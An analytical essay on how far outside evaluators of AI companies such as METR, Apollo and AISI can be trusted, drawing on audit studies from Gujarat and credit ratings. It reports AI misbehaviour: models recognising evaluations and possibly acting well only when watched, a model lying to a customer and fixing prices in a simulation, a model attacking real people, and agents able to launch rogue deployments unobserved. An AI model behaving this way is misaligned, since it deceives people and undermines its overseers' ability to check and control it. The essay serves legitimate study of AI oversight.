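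A pass would have meant that Apollo found no misbehaviour using tests that should have detected it. Apollo decided that its tests could not support that conclusion. Anyone who counts only failing verdicts would find none here and might count Opus 4.6 as a pass, although Apollo did not give it a passing verdict either.

*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, says that Anthropic "buried" this outcome "as a procedural footnote". That is unfair to the presentation, since Anthropic gave Apollo's statement its own heading and introduced it by admitting that the work "did not yield conclusive results". The critique is more persuasive about the consequences, because Anthropic released the model without the assessment and said only that it was still interested in outside testing. Apollo's reason was partly a lack of time, and Anthropic, which controlled the release date,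 could have waited for the further experiments or explained why its other evidence made them unnecessary.

That other evidence included three working days of testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. AISI published its result with a warning that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the tests. AISI had much the same problem as Apollo but chose to report a finding with caveats. Either choice is defensible, though hurried readers are more likely to remember "no sabotage" than the caveat.

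Andon Labs, another outside tester, had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business, and the model fixed prices with competitors and lied to a customer about a refund. Andon Labs had told it that only its final bank balance would count. Anthropic responded by warning developers to be careful with such instructions.

### How evaluation awareness weakens a good result

Evaluation awareness matters because an unsafe model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Suppose that 20% of models are unsafe and that safe models always pass. Unsafe models pass whenever they recognise the test and fail 90% of the time otherwise. If unsafe models recognise 5% of tests, a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to about 3.5%. If they recognise 95% of tests, a pass barely lowers the chance, to about 19%.

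Those figures are based on a worst-case assumption about how an unsafe model would use its knowledge that it is being tested. A model may also notice a test and behave as it would anywhere else, in which case a pass is still as informative. Testers therefore need to know how often a model recognises tests and how that changes its behaviour.

In 2025 the problem of models recognizing tests still looked manageable. Anthropic searched 414 simulated conversations with the final Opus 4 and found only five in which the model appeared to notice that the situation was artificial. Apollo Research saw models say they were being tested and act on it in under 1% of cases, but it was already having to revise its tests because models had noticed flaws, such as a file that supposedly held their successor but was far too small to contain an AI model.

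Counting how often a model says it is being tested can badly underestimate its awareness of tests, because it may recognise a test without saying so. AISI measured remarks and recognition separately in the tests of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic published.

| AISI's measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions that it is in an evaluation | 11.0% of interactions | 2.3% of interactions |
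| Picks out the evaluation from a pair of conversations, when asked | 72% of the time | 80% of the time |
| Recognises a single interaction as an evaluation, when asked | 12.5% of the time | 45.5% of the time |

Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor at telling tests from real use in the paired conversations, where guessing would give 50%, but judged only by its remarks, it would seem much less aware. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its own tests, writing that the model "is not consistently forthright about this awareness". The model made such remarks rarely in AISI's tests but frequently in Apollo's, so the rate evidently depends a great deal on the test.

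### The figure of 96% for Claude Mythos 5.2

On 2 December, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its tests of models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

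The 96% is the share of test runs in which the idea came up, which does not mean that the model was sure or that it behaved better as a result. The figure alone also cannot show how the model behaves in ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 also wondered about evaluations in 90% of its real work, its suspicion would barely help it tell tests from real work. If it did so in only 5% of its real work, it could distinguish them well, and its good behaviour in the test would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. AISI's paired conversations for Opus 4.6 came closer to answering that question because they included real use.

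One of Anthropic's measures comes closer to the effect on behaviour. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the model treats the situation as a test and this seems to influence a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met this description, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without one, readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

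XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported a related disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. Both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they differed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

Suspicion of being tested can also make a model behave worse, so the direction of its effect is uncertain. During one of AISI's hacking evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm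 real people. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

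## METR's terms of access to AI companies

Apollo could test the early Claude Opus 4 only because Anthropic supplied it, and Apollo needed Anthropic's permission to publish its later comparison with the released model. METR depends on companies in the same way. It has described its arrangements in some detail, including parts that reflect badly on it, so its work helps show how a company can influence an assessor it does not pay.

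### What an evaluator needs from the company it judges

To judge the risks from AI that a company uses internally, METR needs access to non-public models and confidential data, conversations with staff who understand that data, and permission to publish. In the pilot project behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also told METR what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

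A company can give an evaluator less access next time, and the evaluator may consider that even if the company makes no threat. If one report embarrasses a company, METR may get an older model or slower answers for the next one, or not be invited at all. As Bot Mutiny reported, METR acknowledged this problem in its November assessment of Anthropic, warning that its willingness to criticise redactions (information removed from its reports at a company's request) could affect its future access.

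Working closely with a company's staff also creates personal ties. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the same conflict to review that person's work.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, which is taking a fee from the company it judges. It also does not accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors, the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* mention commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

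METR uses "significant free tokens" from the companies, which normally charge for their models by the token, a small chunk of text. With $71 million, METR could probably pay for a good deal of ordinary model use, but it could not buy a company's internal records or a model that is not for sale. Its dependence on the companies for access is therefore more serious than its dependence on them for free tokens.

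### From vetoes to redactions

METR's earlier arrangements required it to submit certain reports to the company for review and approval. The resulting edits could be light. When a reader asked what had been redacted from the report on METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato replied that it had removed some details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions.

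In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so METR could judge the redactions in the public version as well as the argument (METR, 2026). An evaluator who sees only the public text has to guess whether the missing parts would change their conclusion.

The four companies in the pilot could not approve or block METR's public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But each company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

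Each company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. A company that disliked the direction of METR's work could therefore have withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part. Nothing suggests that a fifth company joined and left.

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had less protection when they reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they write that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made small changes to the wording and methodology after Anthropic commented, but did not alter its conclusions.

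That review came out on 20 October, under terms that METR had already decided to replace. In a policy published on 14 October, METR sought to limit a company's control to redactions. It also wanted to be able to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. The November assessment followed these rules.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do before publication | What METR disclosed |
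|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies | Leave silently, or withhold its own non-public information | Companies removed some supporting details |
| October review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, and no change to the conclusions |
| November assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

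Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review but removed nothing from it. That review was "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could only redact the November assessment, yet it removed a great deal, probably because METR had detailed data on unreleased models. A company will want to withhold more when an evaluator has seen more, so better access for the evaluator can leave readers with a smaller share of the evidence.

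An unused veto may still affect what authors write, because they know about it. There is no sign that this happened in October, though it would be hard to detect.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, for a total of about 28 person-weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

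According to Brinsa, METR got more access than it had expected and had sole control of its methods and conclusions. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not offer them. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding. But Anthropic presumably had a fair idea of its own figures, and outsiders still don't know them.

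The redactions then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of the redactions difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. It could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it added a table of what it could and could not discuss.

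Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious concern, because if automated research is dangerous, a public account of how one company achieved it could help its rivals achieve it too. But the same concern applies to much of the evidence readers would need to judge whether METR was right, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer. One compromise would be to show the redacted evidence to a second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy, who could check METR's reading of it without informing competitors.

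Fear of leaks is another reason for a company to limit what METR sees. METR (2026) describes precautions that include automated security alerts, periodic reviews of who has access, and tests and audits at least once a year. But METR disclosed in August that thieves had stolen a key to public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

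In November, METR used its right to disclose the effect of redactions to tell readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Without this disclosure, readers might have assumed that the published benchmarks were the main basis for METR's conclusions.

METR's Ajeya Cotra had warned against this kind of reliance six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity. She argued that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. She also thought that much of the talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature, because the companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A financial auditor can compare accounts with established rules, but METR has to decide what the evidence means as well as whether it is accurate, so readers lose more when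 they can't see the evidence.

### Anthropic's programme for outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check that a company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving this access whether or not others did. He also promised to redouble the company's safety work. The cancelled check on computing power might have helped to confirm that it had done so.

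On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company equipment and a workspace in its offices. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

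Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, responded that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded evaluators may do badly on repeatability, because a second team can't repeat a judgement based on private conversations and confidential records the way it can rerun a public benchmark.

Anthropic has warned against reviewers who depend entirely on AI companies. The warning hardly applies to METR's revenue, but it is harder to dismiss for METR's reputation, because much of what sets METR apart from other critics is the information that companies let it see.

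Anthropic also uses other outside evaluators, including Apollo, Andon Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, all of which tested Claude Opus 4.6. Using several makes it harder for one friendly evaluator to determine how the public sees a model, but it also lets Anthropic do without any one of them more easily, as it did when it released Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, can compel an outside review. This power would be most useful if executives didn't want one. The Trust doesn't seem to have compelled any of the METR reviews described here, so the power appears untested.

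### The case against METR as a check on Anthropic

A month before Anthropic's October announcement, SE Gyges (2026) asked *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered no. The essay's main objection is to friendships between METR's staff and employees of AI companies. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to turn down the work if it had to follow the independence rules for accountants.

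Few people are qualified to judge Anthropic's research, and most of them probably know someone who works there, which explains evaluators' ties to the company. Those ties can still do harm, because an evaluator may find it harder to accuse a friend of carelessness than to accuse a stranger, even if both would forgive an honest report.

Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The objection is sound if METR is to do everything Amodei described, because six people can review a risk report but cannot check whether thousands of employees follow the company's safety rules from day to day. But Gyges is unfair to doubt that METR has even a handful of relevant staff, since it lists 27 technical staff.

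The financial argument is weaker. Gyges points out that free tokens are worth money, but accepts that METR would never resell them. He also traces an indirect link between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving used to fund the organisation from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

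Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected this money to reach METR but admits having no proof. METR's stated ban on donations covers employees of AI companies and does not mention investors, so it would not rule out such a grant. Still, $10 million is small compared with the commitments METR announced in August, and METR could probably survive without it.

The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, while a bank can't expel a government supervisor who finds something wrong. Gyges calls this objection the least important, but it may be the strongest. Friendship might affect how METR words a criticism, but without access METR may never find the problem. A reader made a similar point in a comment on METR's pilot report, writing that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

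This makes Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors misleading, at least until a law or an enforceable contract protects the evaluator's access. It is less damaging to METR, which has claimed much less for itself. METR wrote that its pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Years earlier, it had said that it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. A favourable METR report therefore does not establish that a model or company is safe, and METR does not claim that it does.

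### What companies have demonstrably influenced

METR does not seem to protect its access by flattering companies. In May 2026 it published its view that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate. In November METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold that the company had publicly said it was below.

METR has also looked for security weaknesses from inside AI companies. In March it reported on a three-week exercise in which one of its employees attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with similar results. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

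In its pilot report, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make these deployments highly robust, but it expected that to change substantially within months.

These findings are good evidence that METR is willing to displease the companies that give it access, but weaker evidence of what it would do if the stakes were higher, such as when it would have to tell a company just before a launch that its model was too dangerous to release. In both reviews of Anthropic's work on automated research, METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, and neither review delayed a release.

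In its account of the pilot, METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR links these choices to its need for good working relationships, though it stands by its conclusions.

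Dropping a claim that can't be defended is ordinary good practice. But METR might apply this standard more strictly to criticism than to praise, and a report could then be too favorable overall even if every sentence in it were true. Avoiding comparisons also means that readers may not find out which company monitors its agents worst, even if METR knows.

Companies have demonstrably influenced what METR examines and publishes. Anthropic cancelled a check and removed evidence, and METR left out some criticism partly to protect its relationships. There is no comparable evidence that a company has changed one of METR's verdicts. The social ties, free tokens and distant funding links would make such influence possible, but Gyges does not identify any conclusion that METR changed because of them.

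### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator also depends on what a company's employees feel free to tell it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

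METR's role is part of the dispute. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he objected that talking to METR was his job.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can ask its researchers to work with an evaluator and still forbid them to share certain documents or use certain channels. To decide who is right, an outsider would need to know what the three told METR and how, and what OpenAI had authorised.

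Even if OpenAI applied its rules correctly, other employees may now be more cautious. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. METR still published its findings about OpenAI's monitoring systems 13 days after the announcement. But it can disclose only the redactions it knows about, not anything employees were too nervous to mention.

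## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

METR's record doesn't show whether dependence on a company changes an evaluator's verdicts, because nobody has run the same assessment with and without that dependence. Four economists made a similar comparison using pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). They found that auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported illegal pollution as legal. Some of the same audit firms reported much more truthfully under different rules.

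### How factories bought their audits

Since 1996 Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory in the category studied hired a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report the readings to the factory and the regulator.

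The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms for inaccurate reports. The regulator also punished polluters, and in the year before the study it had utilities disconnected at nearly a tenth of the factories that later submitted audits.

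Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. If an auditor and a factory agreed on the result beforehand, the auditor saved the cost of measuring the pollution, and a reputation for leniency could win it more customers. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them.

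### The experiment

The study covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them, 233, for a reformed system that ran through 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
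- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges made unannounced backchecks at a sample of these factories too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

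### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns particulates, tiny particles in the smoke from factory boilers. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met it, but 59% of the backchecks exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
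|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Excess of readings just below the limit in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |

Across all pollutants, the colleges found that about 56% of readings at ordinary factories were compliant, while auditors reported about 85%. Duflo and colleagues conclude from this gap that 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that share by about 80%.

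The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the backchecks did not. Both would have clustered there if factories had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if the government had set the limit at a level most factories could just meet. The colleges also found more very low particulate readings than the auditors did, so auditors were apparently reporting some clean factories as dirtier than they were. This makes sense if they were inventing numbers, since a figure just under the limit was good enough and took no effort to produce.

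Advance notice probably explains little of the gap between the auditors' readings and the unannounced backchecks, because factories in the reformed group had the same notice and their gap nearly disappeared. Factories that knew when the auditor was coming could have run their filters harder that day, which would have led even an honest auditor to record less pollution than a backcheck.

The same audit firms gave different verdicts depending on the rules they were working under, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance if it came from a factory in the reformed group.

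### Whether factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

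The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, and the size of the average effect depends partly on a few extreme readings in the ordinary group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had a history of violations.

The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. When its own inspectors found pollution slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An accurate audit therefore put the worst polluters at much greater risk of these penalties but changed little for factories slightly over the limit.

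The Gujarat government later modified its audit scheme in response to the study, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) adopted part of the design in national rules that August. The rules call for random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits commissioned by the company among an auditor's tasks, without explaining how this fits with random assignment.

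### Which part of the reform worked

Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed, or whether changing who paid the auditors would have made them honest on its own. The fee also nearly doubled, which is a separate change from who paid it. Duflo and colleagues explain that they had too few factories to test each part separately.

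They also doubt that some parts would work alone. If a central pool pays but factories still choose the auditor, a lenient firm still gets more work. Random assignment removes that advantage, but a fee below the cost of measuring gives the auditor a reason to skip the measurements. If the fee rises but nobody checks the auditor's work, the auditor can keep the extra money.

Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. The researchers take this as evidence that the incentive improved reporting. But they had also shown auditors how the pay formula scored their first-year readings, so some auditors may have become more careful because they saw that someone was checking their numbers.

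There is weaker evidence that backchecks also mattered. At ordinary factories, where auditors had not expected backchecks, audit firms that had recently been backchecked reported more accurately. No similar evidence separates the effect of random assignment from that of central payment.

### Competition among credit-rating agencies

If companies can choose their assessors, more competition among assessors might make the verdicts worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied this among credit rating agencies in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* These agencies rate how likely companies are to repay their debts, and the companies usually pay for the ratings.

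Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated credit ratings. Fitch, a smaller rival, then expanded from less than a tenth of ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its growth varied by industry, so Becker and Milbourn could use data from 1995 to 2006 to check whether the two older agencies' ratings changed more where Fitch grew more.

Ratings rose with Fitch's share. For a typical increase of 14 percentage points, about one company in five moved up a step on the rating scale, or one in nine when the researchers followed the same companies over time and controlled for their finances. Ratings also became less informative. Companies with a poor, "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a good, "investment-grade" rating where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

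Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits. If competition reduces those profits, the agency has less to lose by pleasing today's customer. They think it less likely that companies shopped around for the best rating, because the two older agencies rated nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid.

This is much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Nobody assigned Fitch to industries at random, so something else could have both helped Fitch grow and raised ratings. The researchers tested several such explanations, including rapid growth in borrowing, and found little support for them, but they could not rule out every one. Their default figures are also based on fewer than 200 defaults.

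Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the result using the same measure of competition. After controlling for hidden differences between industries, they found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings. A later study of governments' credit ratings, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, another rival, gained share. So it would be unwise to assume that having more AI evaluators will make verdicts either more lenient or stricter.

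### Bias the assessor doesn't notice

The Gujarat auditors who invented readings presumably knew their reports were false, but other assessors may believe their own lenient verdicts. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this idea in experiments, reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They gave 139 professional auditors five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

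The auditors had no real client and nothing to gain from approving the accounts. The consent form's title also included "Auditor independence and bias", which probably made them wary. However, the difference is only modestly significant (p = 0.037), and the two groups did not differ significantly when auditors gave their own valuations.

In the second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated the company's value and could earn a bonus for coming close to an expert valuation of $14 million. Sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers believed their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

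These private estimates did not differ significantly between advisers who received a fixed fee, a share of the client's gains, or the prospect of future work. In a third experiment, the researchers paid all advisers a fixed fee and varied how well they knew their clients, which also had no significant effect. Sellers' advisers still gave higher estimates than buyers' advisers, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million.

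Money and friendship may still matter, because each experiment had only 56 advisers spread over six conditions and could easily have missed a real effect. The advisers also started out openly on one side, which AI evaluators normally don't. But if the finding is right, paying evaluators from a neutral source would not remove all bias, because someone who has spent weeks helping a company strengthen its safety case may judge it too kindly even with no financial reason to.

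### What carries over to AI evaluation

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that an assessor's working conditions can change its verdicts. It also shows the risk of relying on formal safeguards, since Gujarat already had certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification. But the rate of false reporting there can't be used to estimate the rate in AI, where evaluators have different motives and nobody has done the equivalent of the backchecks.

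Those backchecks depended on conditions that AI evaluators often lack. The law set a limit for each pollutant, and a college could measure the same chimney again with the same method a few days later. Credit ratings are harder to check because a default may come years later, but investors eventually learn which borrowers failed to pay. Evaluators may never learn whether they were right to judge that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe, because if no catastrophe happens, people may have been lucky.

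Some AI results, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, are closer to pollution readings. A second team could repeat the measurement if it had the same version of the model and an agreed method. Without an agreed method, different results do not show who was wrong, as with METR's and Anthropic's conflicting scores for the same Claude model. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges followed the same standard procedures, so a large and consistent gap between their readings was good evidence of false reporting.

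Broader judgements are much harder to repeat. In its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR noted that the report "relies substantially on non-public evidence", including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of faster research. Even people who follow the subject closely can disagree widely about the underlying quantity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI had sped up the staff's work about 1.55 times, far below the fourfold gain in its title. Looking for clusters can't help check a single figure such as Anthropic's 1.97.

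Central payment would help an evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it judges, but it would do little for METR, which already works unpaid. The closest equivalent for METR would be a rule that let someone other than the company decide who gets access and what they may see.

Random assignment would also be harder for AI assessments than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the study's first year. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they have different specialities. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit a reviewer of internal AI research. But longer assignments also give evaluators more time to adopt the company's point of view.

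Paying evaluators for accuracy is the hardest part of the experiment to copy. If nobody can establish the true level of risk, a funder could only reward evaluators for agreeing with one another, which might lead them all to give the expected answer. It would be safer to limit such rewards to results that another team can reproduce.

More accurate verdicts would not necessarily change what companies do. In Gujarat, accurate audits reduced pollution mainly at the factories that had most to fear from the regulator. An AI company that can release its model whatever the evaluator concludes has less reason to respond to an honest failing verdict.

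## The AI Safety Index and other public scorecards

Some assessors do give failing marks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave an F to three of the nine companies in its AI Safety Index, and no company got better than a C+. The Institute has interests of its own, but it relies mostly on published material, so a company can't punish it by withdrawing access to a model. At most, a company can ignore the Institute's questionnaire.

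### How the Index grades a company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) groups its 37 indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The Institute's staff compile the evidence on each indicator. Seven outside reviewers, mostly professors, read it and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

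Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and this can affect the grade more than the measurements do. On HELM Safety, a Stanford University benchmark of harmful answers, the models from xAI and Google DeepMind have the same listed average, 0.87 out of 1. (Google's average seems to leave out a test on which its model scored zero, and including it would give 0.70.) Yet xAI got an F for current harms and Google DeepMind got a C. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images, including images of minors. Giving those reports more weight than a benchmark is reasonable, but another panel might have weighed the two differently.

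The Institute describes its standards as absolute, meaning a company's grade should not depend on how other companies do. For risk assessment, an A requires comprehensive tests, independent review and "no serious harm potential", while an F means there is no credible assessment and serious harm is uncontrolled. These descriptions combine the quality of the testing with the danger of the model, so a company that barely tests a fairly harmless model fits none of them.

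### How many companies failed

The Institute converts scores to letters using the American grade-point scale, on which a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a D- 0.7 and an F zero. It appears to round down. All 24 overall grades in the last three editions fit this rule. In late 2025, for example, Alibaba Cloud received a D- with a score of 0.98, just short of the 1.0 needed for a D.

| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Published grade | Nearest grade |
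|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

If the Institute rounded to the nearest grade instead of down, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would fail. Mistral would be close to a D-, since the midpoint between an F and a D- is 0.35. Rounding down matters most at the bottom of the scale because no grade lies between 0 and 0.7, which makes the F band about twice as wide as most of the others.

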